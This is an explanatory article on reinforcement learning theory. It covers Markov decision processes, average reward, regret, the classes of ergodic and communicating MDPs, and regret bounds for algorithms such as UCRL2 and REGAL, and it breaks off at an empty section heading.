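# Ergodicity in reinforcement learning and when regret is a valid measure of performance

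## Decision processes, long-run reward and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn by acting and collecting rewards. An agent's regret is how much less reward it collects over some period than it would have collected by acting in a better way. Most of the theory judges agents by how slowly their regret grows, usually on the assumption, loosely called ergodicity, that the agent can recover from any mistake. Many real mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

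### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. At each time step, the agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions its movements, and the reward one point per parcel delivered.

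The Markov property means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the robot's motors wear out with use, its position and charge are no longer enough to predict what happens next, so the modeler has to add wear to the state or give up the Markov property.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, define it as a mapping from every state to a probability distribution over the actions available there. A policy of this kind, which looks only at the current state, is stationary. A learner is something more complicated. In the setting of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, it starts out knowing which states and actions exist but not the rewards or the transition probabilities, and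 its choice at each step may depend on everything it has seen so far. (With the probabilities in hand there would be nothing to learn, and finding the best policy would be a matter of computation.)

Much of the theory divides the agent's experience into episodes. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023), an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, after which the agent returns to a starting state. Games and simulators work this way. A reset undoes any damage the agent did in the last episode but lets it keep what it learned. Without resets, there is one continuing run, and the agent has to carry on from whatever state its actions have led to.

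### Three ways to add up reward

W(π, s, T) denotes the expected total reward that policy π collects in T steps from state s. In an episode of fixed length, this total is the policy's value and is enough to compare policies. In a run with no end, the total usually grows without limit, so comparing policies requires a different measure.

One option is discounting. Choose a factor γ between 0 and 1 and let each reward count γ times as much as the one before it:

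V(π, s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discounted sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says one motive for γ is that it gives a simple form to the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The book adds that in practice γ becomes one more setting to tune.

The choice of γ matters a lot when some actions are irreversible. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step for ten steps and then enters a state it can never leave, where it earns nothing, while another earns 0.5 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first policy has the higher discounted value, about 6.5 compared with 5. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 9.6 and 50, so the second policy is better.

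The other option is the long-run average reward per step, or gain:

g(π, s) = limit of W(π, s, T) / T as T goes to infinity

Here the dead end has a gain of 0 and the steady policy a gain of 0.5, whatever happens in the first ten steps. The gain ignores every finite stretch of time, and that is also its weakness, since it can't tell a policy that reaches a good state at once from one that takes a thousand steps to get there. A second quantity, the bias, picks up the difference. Dewanto and colleagues describe the total reward as roughly a straight line in T, with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept:

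W(π, s, T) ≈ T × gain + bias

Suppose an agent is three steps away from a spot where it can earn 1 per step forever. If it walks straight there, it collects T − 3 in T steps, so its gain is 1 and its bias is −3. When γ is close to 1, the agent's discounted value is approximately the gain divided by (1 − γ), plus the bias. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 97.03 and the approximation gives 100 − 3 = 97. The difference goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias through this limit.

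The gain is a function of the starting state s. Often the best achievable gain is the same from every state, so s can be dropped, but *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that the optimal gain can differ from one state to another.

### Regret

Regret compares the learner L with some other policy c, the comparator, over the same T steps and from the same starting state:

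Regret(T) = W(c, s, T) − W(L, s, T)

The comparator is usually an optimal policy for the true MDP. Papers on average reward tend to define regret slightly differently. Jaksch and colleagues, and later Boone and Zhang (2024) in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, subtract the reward the learner collected from T times the optimal gain. Even a perfect agent in the three-step example has a regret of 3 under this definition. The discrepancy is harmless as long as the agent can get from any state to any other, because it then stays below a fixed bound however large T becomes.

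If regret grows more slowly than T, then Regret(T)/T goes to zero and the learner's average reward approaches the comparator's. A regret of √T, for example, means a total loss of 100 over 10,000 steps and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. With a regret of 0.1T, the average loss stays at 0.1 per step however long the learner runs. Theorists call growth slower than T sublinear regret, and they call an algorithm that guarantees it a no-regret algorithm. The second name is a little misleading, because the total loss may still grow without limit.

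Regret also includes the reward an agent loses while it is learning. Another approach is to evaluate only the agent's final policy, however poorly it performed while experimenting. Foster and Rakhlin use the example of a doctor who tries out treatments on a series of patients. Regret depends on how well all the patients fare, including the early ones, and not just on whether the doctor eventually finds the best treatment. Including performance during learning seems right for an agent that learns while deployed.

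In episodic problems, T is normally the number of episodes, and each episode adds to the regret the difference between the optimal policy's value and the value of the policy the learner used. Regret suits discounted problems less well. Jaksch and colleagues observe that adding up the shortfall at each state the learner visits counts a late loss as much as an early one, which goes against the idea of discounting.

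### A bandit with two arms

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed mean that the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees only the reward from the arm it chose.

Suppose there are two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Each pull of the worse arm lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so regret is 0.1 times the expected number of such pulls. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, states this decomposition for any number of arms. A learner that always pulls the worse arm has a regret of 0.1T after T pulls, or 1,000 after 10,000 pulls.

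Now let the learner explore first and then commit: it pulls each arm m times and sticks with whichever did better. The exploration costs 0.1m. After that the learner loses something only if luck has misled it about which arm is better, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially in m. With a gap of 0.1, the bound in *Online Learning* becomes

Regret(T) ≤ 0.1m + 0.1(T − 2m) × e^(−m/400)

For T = 10,000 and m = 1,200, the first term is 120 and the second is about 38, so the regret is at most 158, compared with 1,000 from pulling only the worse arm. For a million pulls and m = 3,200, the bound slightly more than doubles to about 353, while the regret from pulling only the worse arm rises a hundredfold to 100,000.

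These figures are also larger than necessary. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the chance of picking the wrong one after 1,200 pulls of each is less than one in a million. Exploring such arms for only 200 pulls each would reduce the expected regret over 10,000 pulls to roughly 40.

Some exploration is necessary, however. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the second arm gives 0 on its first pull and the learner never pulls it again. In those runs the learner earns 0.25 less per pull than the second arm would give on average, so its expected regret over T pulls is at least about T/16, which is linear in T.

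Choosing m well, as above, requires knowing the gap. Without that knowledge, explore-then-commit guarantees a regret on the order of T^(2/3), and better methods reach about √T. The best known, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest sum. The margin shrinks as an arm gets more pulls, so the learner soon moves on if the arm is not good. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate for every possible pair of arms.

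### What the bandit leaves out

All of these learners make mistakes on purpose. They can do so because, after a wrong pull, they still have the same two arms with the same averages. In an MDP, a wrong action also changes the state. Jaksch and colleagues identify this as the difference from the bandit, because exploring may take the learner into a "bad part" of the process, and it then needs time to get out.

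The bias measures this loss. Boone and Zhang study processes in which the agent can always return to the good states, and there the loss from an action combines the reward it forgoes now with the worse position it leads to. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 per step by staying in one spot. If it makes a single unrewarded move to the place three steps away, it loses 4, because it also earns nothing on the three steps back. In a bandit it would lose only 1. If the way back took 300 steps, it would lose 301.

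Exploration is harder when states change, even if resets undo all damage. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state, the other rules out any reward for that episode, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. With 20 steps, an agent that acts at random reaches the end about once in a million episodes, and until then it has no reward to learn from. More careful algorithms avoid needing exponentially many episodes by seeking out the states and actions they have tried least.

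A mistake loses more reward when the way back is long, and learning is slower when the search is hard, but the agent can still learn in both cases. Having no way back can make learning impossible. Plaut and colleagues describe the simplest such case, which they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell them apart before choosing. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, the optimal gain is 1 in front of the doors and 0 behind the bad one.

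Explore-then-commit does not help here, because the first trial already commits the agent to a door. An agent that picks a door by coin toss has an expected regret of about T/2 against a comparator that takes the good door, and no learner can guarantee less for both arrangements of the doors. An agent that always goes left has a regret of about T if the good door is on the right and none if it is on the left, even though it is equally capable in both cases. Behind the bad door, all actions are equally good, so an agent there makes no further mistakes but still receives no reward.

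In the bandit, low regret is equivalent to good performance, and a learner does badly only because of its method. In the two-door example, a learner may have large regret through no fault of its own, or small regret through luck. Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids such cases by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error, for instance through resets or because every state can be reached from every other. This assumption doesn't always hold in real environments, which raises the question of when low regret means that an agent performs well.

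## What makes a decision process ergodic

Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on which states it can still reach afterwards. The word "ergodic" comes from the theory of Markov chains. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once the agent commits to a stationary policy, because the probabilities of moving from one state to another are then fixed.

### Markov chains

Suppose a robot moves between three places, A, B and C. At A, it stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes to B. From B it always goes to C, and from C it always goes back to A. It gets a reward of 1 per step at A, 0 at B and 0.5 at C.

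This chain is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other. A state is recurrent if the chain is certain to come back to it, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. Any chain with finitely many states has at least one recurrent class. Once the chain enters this set of states, it never leaves and keeps revisiting each of them. The chain may also have transient states, which it eventually leaves for good. The robot's three states form a single recurrent class.

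A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after one more step of the chain. For the robot, it is 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Huang (2020) recalls in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that in an irreducible chain, the stationary probability of a state is 1 divided by the average time the chain takes to return to it. The robot returns to A after one step half the time and after three steps otherwise, which averages to two steps and gives A its probability of 1/2.

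If a finite chain has only one recurrent class, the average reward over a single run converges with probability 1 to the average under the stationary distribution, wherever the run starts. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use this theorem to relate ergodic chains to long-run reward in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. The robot's average converges to 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.625, so one long run is enough to measure the gain. With two recurrent classes, the average converges to the value for whichever class the run ends up in, so two runs of the same policy can have different long-run averages.

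Many authors call a chain ergodic only if it is also aperiodic. If the robot never stayed at A, it would return there every third step. Its average reward would still converge to 0.5, but the probability of finding it at A at a given step would keep switching between 0 and 1. An aperiodic chain has no such fixed cycle. Periodicity complicates the mathematics more than it endangers the agent, and in an irreducible chain a small chance of staying in one state for another step removes it.

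### From ergodic to multichain

An MDP contains many Markov chains, one for each stationary policy. The classes of MDP differ in what they require of these chains, and in whether they require it of every policy or only of some. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, list the first four of the following:

- Ergodic, or recurrent: under every policy, all the states together form one recurrent class.
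- Unichain: every policy has one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states.
- Communicating: for any two states, some policy leads from the one to the other.
- Weakly communicating: there is a communicating set of states, plus possibly some states that every policy eventually leaves for good.
- Multichain: the general case, where the long-run outcome may depend on the start or on an irreversible choice.

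The robot now has two actions in each place. "Move" takes it from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. "Wait" keeps it where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise has the same effect as "move". The robot keeps going round the loop under every policy, so the MDP is ergodic. The best policy is to wait at A and move at B and C, which gives the chain above and a gain of 0.625. The table shows the results of four cumulative changes, each to the effect of one action in one place.

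| Change | Class | Optimal gain from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ergodic | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Waiting at C always works | Unichain and communicating | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Waiting at A always works too | Communicating, not unichain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving from A leads to C instead of B | Weakly communicating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving from C fails, so the robot stays there | Multichain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

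Once waiting at C always works, a robot that waits there never visits A or B again, so the MDP is no longer ergodic. Once waiting at A works as well, the policy of waiting in both places has two recurrent classes, so the MDP is no longer unichain. The robot can still leave either place, however, so it has lost nothing permanently. When moving from A leads to C, the robot cannot return to B, but every policy leaves B anyway. Only the last change makes a mistake permanent, because a robot at A can then either stay and earn 1 per step forever or move once and earn 0.5 per step forever.

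An MDP can violate the unichain condition even if every mistake is recoverable. Any robot that can stand still in two different places violates it, even if the robot can always walk from one place to the other. Feinberg and Yang (2008) make this point in more general terms in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*. A unichain MDP can also contain a one-way passage, provided every policy eventually goes through it. If moving from C failed but waiting at A still worked only half the time, every robot would end up at C, and the gain would be 0.5 from every starting state. Every unichain MDP and every communicating MDP is weakly communicating, but neither class contains the other.

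The classes depend on which transitions are possible, not on how quickly the agent can move between states. If moving from C to A worked once in a million attempts, the last MDP in the table would be weakly communicating again, with an optimal gain of 1 from every state. But a robot at C would still need about a million steps to get back, so the change would hardly matter in a run of a thousand steps. The diameter does reflect travel time, since it is the longest expected time to get from one state to another using the fastest policy for that pair.

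Feinberg and Yang call an MDP multichain if at least one policy has multiple recurrent classes, as do Zurek and Chen (2024) in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*. By that definition, an MDP can be both communicating and multichain. The multichain MDPs that cause problems for regret are those that are not weakly communicating, so from here on "multichain" refers only to them.

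### Competing uses of "ergodic"

Baumann and colleagues take the strict definition, which requires one recurrent class under every policy, from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. Some work on regret also requires every chain to be aperiodic, including *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which notes that such an MDP is "explorative by itself". The agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, even if it makes no effort to explore.

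Research on safe exploration often uses "ergodic" in a much weaker sense. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), ergodicity means that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use the word in the same way and add that the agent can recover from every mistake in such an environment. Puterman calls these MDPs "communicating".

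*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. When there are finitely many states, this is equivalent to the MDP being communicating. A policy that visits every state infinitely often leads from any state to any other. Conversely, in a communicating MDP, choosing actions uniformly at random visits every state infinitely often. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that because the random policy gives every action some probability, it has some chance of following any route another policy could take. This may take a very long time, as the combination lock showed.

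The choice of definition affects what a theorem covers. The robot that can wait indefinitely at A or at C, and can always reach both, lives in an ergodic MDP by Cohen and colleagues' definition but not by Puterman's. A regret bound for strictly ergodic MDPs therefore does not cover this robot, although none of its mistakes is permanent. The definition also affects how serious it is that real systems are not ergodic. In the strict sense this is nearly always true and not very worrying, since a system that can stand still in two places is already not ergodic. In the weak sense it means that something can go wrong permanently. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* raises this second concern, arguing that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

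(Baumann and colleagues also speak of ergodic rewards, meaning that the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. That is a property of the stream of rewards under a given policy, and not of the agent's ability to get back.)

### One optimal gain or several

In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every state. If the robot can earn 1 per step in the long run starting from A, it can earn the same starting from C by walking to A and then acting as if it had started there. The walk takes a finite number of steps on average, so the reward lost on the way doesn't affect the long-run average. For the same reason, states that every policy leaves for good make no difference. Zurek and Chen note that such an MDP always has an optimal policy with a single recurrent class. For the robot, that policy is to go to A and stay there.

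If there is no way back from C to A, the argument fails, and the optimal gain can depend on the starting state. It would still be the same from every state if C gave a reward of 2 per step instead of 0.5, because the robot would do best to go to C from anywhere and would have no reason to return. Bartlett and Tewari use a two-state example of this kind, in which the agent can move from a slightly worse state to a better one but not back. The example is not strictly weakly communicating, although they present it that way, because the agent can also stay in the worse state forever, but the optimal gain is the same from both states.

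Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, shows that an MDP that is not weakly communicating has a single optimal gain only if the rewards are favourable. Such an MDP has two states where the agent can keep returning to either, but cannot get from one of them to the other. Any large enough reward in the unreachable state gives the two states different optimal gains. Weakly communicating MDPs are therefore the largest class for which the transitions alone guarantee a single optimal gain.

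In the general case, the optimal gain comes from two equations, one nested inside the other. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to s′, g(s) the optimal gain and h(s) a relative value, which plays the part of the bias. The gain equation is

g(s) = max over all actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

and the value equation is

g(s) + h(s) = max over a in A\*(s) of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

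where the sums run over all next states s′, and A\*(s) contains only the actions that achieve the maximum in the gain equation.

The gain equation removes every action that would lower the best long-run average the agent can still achieve. In the multichain version of the robot's world, g is 1 at A and 0.5 at B and C. Waiting at A keeps g at 1 and moving lowers it to 0.5, so A\*(A) contains only waiting. The value equation then ranks the remaining actions by their immediate reward plus the value of the position they lead to. At B, moving on ranks above waiting because B gives no reward.

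Neither equation is sufficient by itself. The gain equation doesn't include rewards, so it also holds if g is 7 everywhere. An agent that avoids irreversible losses may still fail to use its opportunities. In the weakly communicating version, a robot can wait at C forever for 0.5 per step while a gain of 1 remains available the whole time. The value equation does not fix the relative values of regions that the agent must not move between. In the multichain version, h could be 10 higher at C than at A and both equations would still hold. A robot at A that ignored the gain equation and used only h would then walk into C and stay there.

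When g is the same in every state, every action satisfies the gain equation, which leaves only the value equation, with a single unknown gain. In the multichain version, no single gain satisfies the value equation in every state. It would have to be exactly 0.5 at C and, with both actions allowed, at least 1 at A.

### Bather's decomposition

Existing learning methods handle the single equation much better than the nested pair. Huizhen Yu and Isaiah Heidt, in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (October 2026), get around the problem by first dividing the MDP into parts that are each communicating. They use a decomposition that the statistician John Bather published in 1973, which works as follows:

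1. Find all the closed communicating classes. These are sets of states that no action can lead out of, and inside which the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. Find the transient states from which every policy ends up in one of those classes.
3. Set both groups aside. Among the states that are left, delete every action that could lead out of the remainder, and start again.

In the multichain version of the robot's world, C is a closed class, and B is transient because every policy leads from it to C. If we delete the action of moving from A, the robot can only wait there, so A forms its own class, and moving from A is an exit. In the two-door example, the place behind each door is a closed class, and the place in front of them is transient because every action leads through one of the doors.

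Together, the classes contain every state that an agent can keep visiting in the long run. Every recurrent class of every stationary policy lies inside one of them, and for each one, some policy stays there and keeps visiting all its states. An agent that avoids actions leading out of its class can always return to a state it has left, so it can explore with a standard method.

The remaining step is to decide in each class whether to stay or leave. Yu and Heidt shrink each class to a single state and add an option to stop, whose reward is the best gain possible inside the class. All other actions have zero reward, so the best total reward in this smaller problem equals the optimal gain in the original. At A, the robot compares 1 for stopping with 0.5 for leaving.

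The algorithm learns the gain of each class and the decisions between classes at the same time, using forms of Q-learning for both. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it after every observed transition. Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimated gains converge to the optimal ones, and that after some finite time every policy the algorithm produces is gain-optimal.

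This improves on methods that need a communicating MDP, but it doesn't protect an agent that has only one run. The algorithm needs the transition graph in advance, meaning the possible next states for each state and action but not their probabilities, and this graph already shows which moves are irreversible. The algorithm also needs continuing data from every class. Yu and Heidt point out that a single run may not provide this, so the data may have to come from a simulator or several runs. An agent in front of the two doors could tell from the graph that neither door opens again, but it would still need samples from behind both to find out which side has the high reward. Yu and Heidt suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring, but an agent with only one run can get stuck by doing so.

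Even a gain-optimal policy can lose a lot of reward before it settles into its long-run behavior. In one of the paper's examples, the best plan is to leave a class through a particular state. The agent can go there directly, losing K in reward, or take one extra step and collect a reward of 2 on the way. Both routes lead to the same gain. If the basic algorithm looks for the shortest route to the exit, it loses K, however large K is. Another algorithm in the paper avoids most of this loss by aiming for policies with nearly optimal bias.

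### Testing which class an MDP belongs to

Given the transition graph, it is easy to check whether an MDP is weakly communicating. Feinberg and Yang report that Lodewijk Kallenberg gave polynomial-time tests for weakly communicating and communicating MDPs in 2002, and that Bather's decomposition can also be computed in polynomial time.

The unichain condition is much harder to test. Tsitsiklis proves that deciding whether some policy has more than one recurrent class is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case unless P = NP. Checking every policy is impractical for large MDPs because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

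An example from Feinberg and Yang shows that knowing which one-step transitions are possible is not enough to tell whether an MDP is unichain. Take four states with three actions in each. In one MDP, each action leads with certainty to a different one of the other three states. A policy can then alternate between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, depending on where it starts, which makes two recurrent classes. In a second MDP, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability 1/2 each. Every recurrent class then has at least three states, so four states cannot contain two classes. Both MDPs allow a step from every state to every other, but only the second is unichain.

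Tsitsiklis's proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in any of three ways. The MDP has two hubs, plus a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. To keep the hubs in separate recurrent classes, a policy must send one of each variable's two states back to the first hub and the other back to the second, which sets the variable's truth value. The first hub also leads at random to states that represent the clauses, and the policy must return from each of these to the first hub. It can do so only if the chosen truth values satisfy every clause. A fast test for whether any policy produces two recurrent classes would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

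Feinberg and Yang give a polynomial-time test of the unichain condition for MDPs in which some state is recurrent under every policy, as an empty queue often is, or in which the agent can choose to stay in some state forever. Tsitsiklis concludes that weakly communicating is the natural condition for a constant optimal gain, since it is more general and easier to check. He still sees a use for the unichain condition when the agent must also keep some long-run average cost within a limit, because it then guarantees that a stationary policy is optimal.

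These tests are of little use to a learner that doesn't know the transition graph. If it hasn't found a way back from some state, the way back may not exist or may just be rare, and the learner can't tell which from any finite amount of experience. It also can't find out whether an untried action is reversible without taking it.

### What resets do

Many episodic tasks contain states from which the agent cannot recover during the episode, such as a lost game of chess or a robot lying on its back. The reset at the end of the episode returns the agent to a starting state. Huang describes the whole learning process as one endless MDP, in which the last state of each episode leads to the beginning of the next, whatever the agent does. From any state, the agent reaches the end of the episode, and from there it can reach any state that some policy reaches from the start. The MDP is therefore communicating,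 if we exclude states that no policy reaches.

Huang proves the stronger result that every policy has a single recurrent class and a unique stationary distribution. The proof requires the average episode length to be finite under every policy, which a time limit ensures. It does not cover balancing a pole without a time limit, because a good enough policy might keep the pole up forever and never reach a reset.

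Suppose the agent in front of the two doors is reset every ten steps. It spends one step choosing a door and nine behind it, so choosing the bad door loses a reward of 9 instead of all future reward. Always taking the good door now has a gain of 0.9. Huang proves that, in general, the expected reward per episode equals the gain times the average episode length, which here is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Fixed-length episodes make the process periodic. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Huang found that the distribution of states kept fluctuating without converging. Adding an idle step at the start of randomly chosen episodes removes the periodicity without changing which policies are best.

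A reset may not restore every part of the state. If someone puts a fallen robot back on its feet but doesn't repair a cracked joint, the damage carries over into the next episode, so the process may not be communicating even with resets.

Huang also argues the reverse, that assuming ergodicity amounts to assuming hidden resets. In an ergodic task without resets, some state keeps recurring, and each return to it could count as the start of a new episode. Huang concludes that a truly continuing task cannot be ergodic.

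## Why regret stays small when mistakes can be undone

In a communicating MDP, an agent can always recover from a mistake, but recovering takes time, and the agent may earn little reward meanwhile. A proof that regret stays small must bound the total loss from all such recoveries, for an agent that doesn't know beforehand which actions are mistakes. Jaksch and colleagues gave the standard proof, for an algorithm called UCRL2, and much of the later work on single runs without resets refines the algorithm or the proof. Below, rewards lie between 0 and 1, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the diameter.

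### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 extends the upper confidence bound idea from bandits to MDPs. It keeps track of which MDPs are compatible with its data and acts as if the most favorable of them were the true one. It works in phases:

1. For every action in every state, compute the average reward so far and the frequency of each next state.
2. Form the set of plausible MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a margin of these averages.
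3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest optimal gain, together with its optimal policy.
4. Follow that policy until the agent has tried some action in some state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then start a new phase.

For an action that the agent has tried N times by step t, the transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

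√(14 S log(2At/δ) / N)

where δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. These margins are wide. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, an action that the agent has tried 10,000 times in a million steps still has a margin of about 0.51. The width makes it very unlikely that the true MDP ever falls outside the set.

Step 3 searches infinitely many MDPs by planning in one larger MDP, where choosing an action also means choosing its reward and transition probabilities from within the margins. The most favorable choice is easy to compute. It moves as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. In the example above, it moves about 0.26.

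Optimism works because it corrects itself. If the true MDP is in the set, the gain of the optimistic model is at least the true optimal gain, apart from a small computational error. If the agent's policy earns as much as the model predicts, it has no regret. If it earns less, the model is wrong about some of the state-action pairs the agent is visiting, and the new data will narrow the margin for those pairs.

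The doubling rule in step 4 keeps the number of phases small. With 10 states and 4 actions, UCRL2 changes its policy at most about 1,500 times in a trillion steps. This matters because every change may find the agent in a bad place for the new policy. (Jaksch and colleagues call the phases episodes, but there are no resets between them.)

### Where the proof needs a way back

Let G be the gain of the optimistic model and u(s) the relative value of state s in it. In that model, the value equation holds for the action a that the agent takes:

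G + u(s) = r̃(s, a) + Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

Here r̃ and p̃ are the model's reward and transition probabilities, while r and p are the true ones. Since G is at least the optimal gain, the regret from this step is at most G − r(s, a), which equals

[r̃ − r] + Σ (p̃ − p) u(s′) + [Σ p u(s′) − u(s)]

The first bracketed term is the error about the reward, which is no worse than in a bandit. The last bracketed term is the expected change in the value of the agent's position. These changes nearly cancel over a phase, because each step starts in the position where the previous one ended. Their sum is at most D per phase, plus random fluctuations that total about D√T over the whole run.

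The sum in the middle is the error about where the action leads, and its size depends on how much the values of states can differ. Jaksch and colleagues prove that no two states differ in value by more than D. From any state x, the agent can take the fastest route to any other state y, which needs at most D steps on average, and then carry on as if it had started there. It misses at most D in rewards along the way, so x is worth at most D less than y. The argument also holds in the optimistic model, since the true transition probabilities are among the options there.

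The proof uses recoverability to limit how much regret an error in the model can add. Suppose the model gives an action a 0.3 chance of leading to a good state instead of a bad one, and the true chance is 0.2. With a diameter of 100, the error adds at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the regret each time the agent takes the action. If the agent could not return from the bad state, the two states could differ in value by all the reward still to come, and the same error could add a tenth of that reward to the regret.

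The rest is bookkeeping. Each margin shrinks like 1/√N, so the margins over N tries of one action add up to roughly √N, and over T steps and all SA pairs of state and action they add up to a multiple of √(SAT). Multiplying by D and by the factor √S in the margin gives the final result. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T above 1,

Regret(T) ≤ 34 D S √(A T log(T/δ))

The result holds for every communicating MDP, meaning every MDP with a finite diameter D. An earlier result by Auer and Ortner needed the stronger assumption of ergodicity. The analysis uses D, but UCRL2 doesn't need it as an input.

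The same reasoning applies to an MDP that changes occasionally. Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at growing intervals, discarding everything it has learned. As long as the diameter never exceeds D, the agent can still get back to the good states after a restart. Its regret over ℓ periods, measured against the best policy for each period, is of order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √A, up to a logarithmic factor.

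### How close UCRL2 is to the best possible

Jaksch and colleagues also construct MDPs that are hard for every learner. The agent earns 1 per step in good states and 0 in bad ones, and each move between the two kinds takes about D/4 steps. Among roughly SA/4 actions in the bad states, a single one leads back slightly faster than the others. To find it, the agent has to compare them all, and it learns little from each slow trip. If its advantage is small enough for the given T, the agent cannot identify it in time, and the expected regret is at least

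0.015 √(DSAT)

for S and A of at least 10, T of at least DSA, and a diameter that is not too small. That is the theorem as stated. The last line of the proof has D/4 and roughly S/2 and A/2 in place of D, S and A, so the constant that it supports is nearer 0.004. The order of growth is the same.

The two bounds are far apart. For S = A = 10, D = 100, δ = 0.05 and a trillion steps, the upper bound is about 6 × 10¹¹, or 60% of the maximum possible reward. The lower bound is 1.5 million, even with the larger constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS). Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right exponents.

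For a fixed MDP, regret eventually grows much more slowly than √T. If the best policy's gain exceeds the next best policy's by some gap, the expected regret of UCRL2 is of order D²S²A log(T)/gap, plus a constant that depends on the MDP. The lower bound is consistent with this because its hard MDPs have a smaller gap for larger T.

### From diameter to bias span

The diameter is often a crude measure of the reward lost to a mistake, because it counts only the steps of the return trip. It also counts trips that no sensible agent would make. Bartlett and Tewari replace it with the bias span H. They prove that the bias of a better state exceeds that of a worse one by at most the optimal gain times the travel time from the worse state to the better one. Only trips towards better states matter, so H is never more than D and can be far smaller.

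Suppose an agent earns 0.99 per step in one state and 1 in another, and each step in the worse state gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to the better one. The agent can never return to the worse state, so the diameter is infinite. An agent that starts in the worse state earns 0.01 less per step for 1,000 steps on average, so H is only 10.

Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, resembles UCRL2 but picks the plausible MDP with the highest value of the gain minus a multiple of the bias span. It therefore avoids models in which some states are much better than others, unless the gain is high enough to compensate. The right multiple depends on how often the agent will visit each state in the next phase, which the agent cannot know in advance, so this version is not usable. A variant, REGAL.C, takes an upper limit on H as input and ignores every MDP whose bias span exceeds that limit. Its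 regret in any weakly communicating MDP is of order H S √(AT), up to logarithmic factors.

The limit is needed because the optimistic model may have a larger span than the true MDP. The UCRL2 proof bounds the model's span by the true diameter, but the true span gives no such bound. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed REGAL.D, a variant that uses guesses to find a suitable setting without knowing H. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) reports a major flaw in REGAL.D's proof.

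### States that cannot be reached

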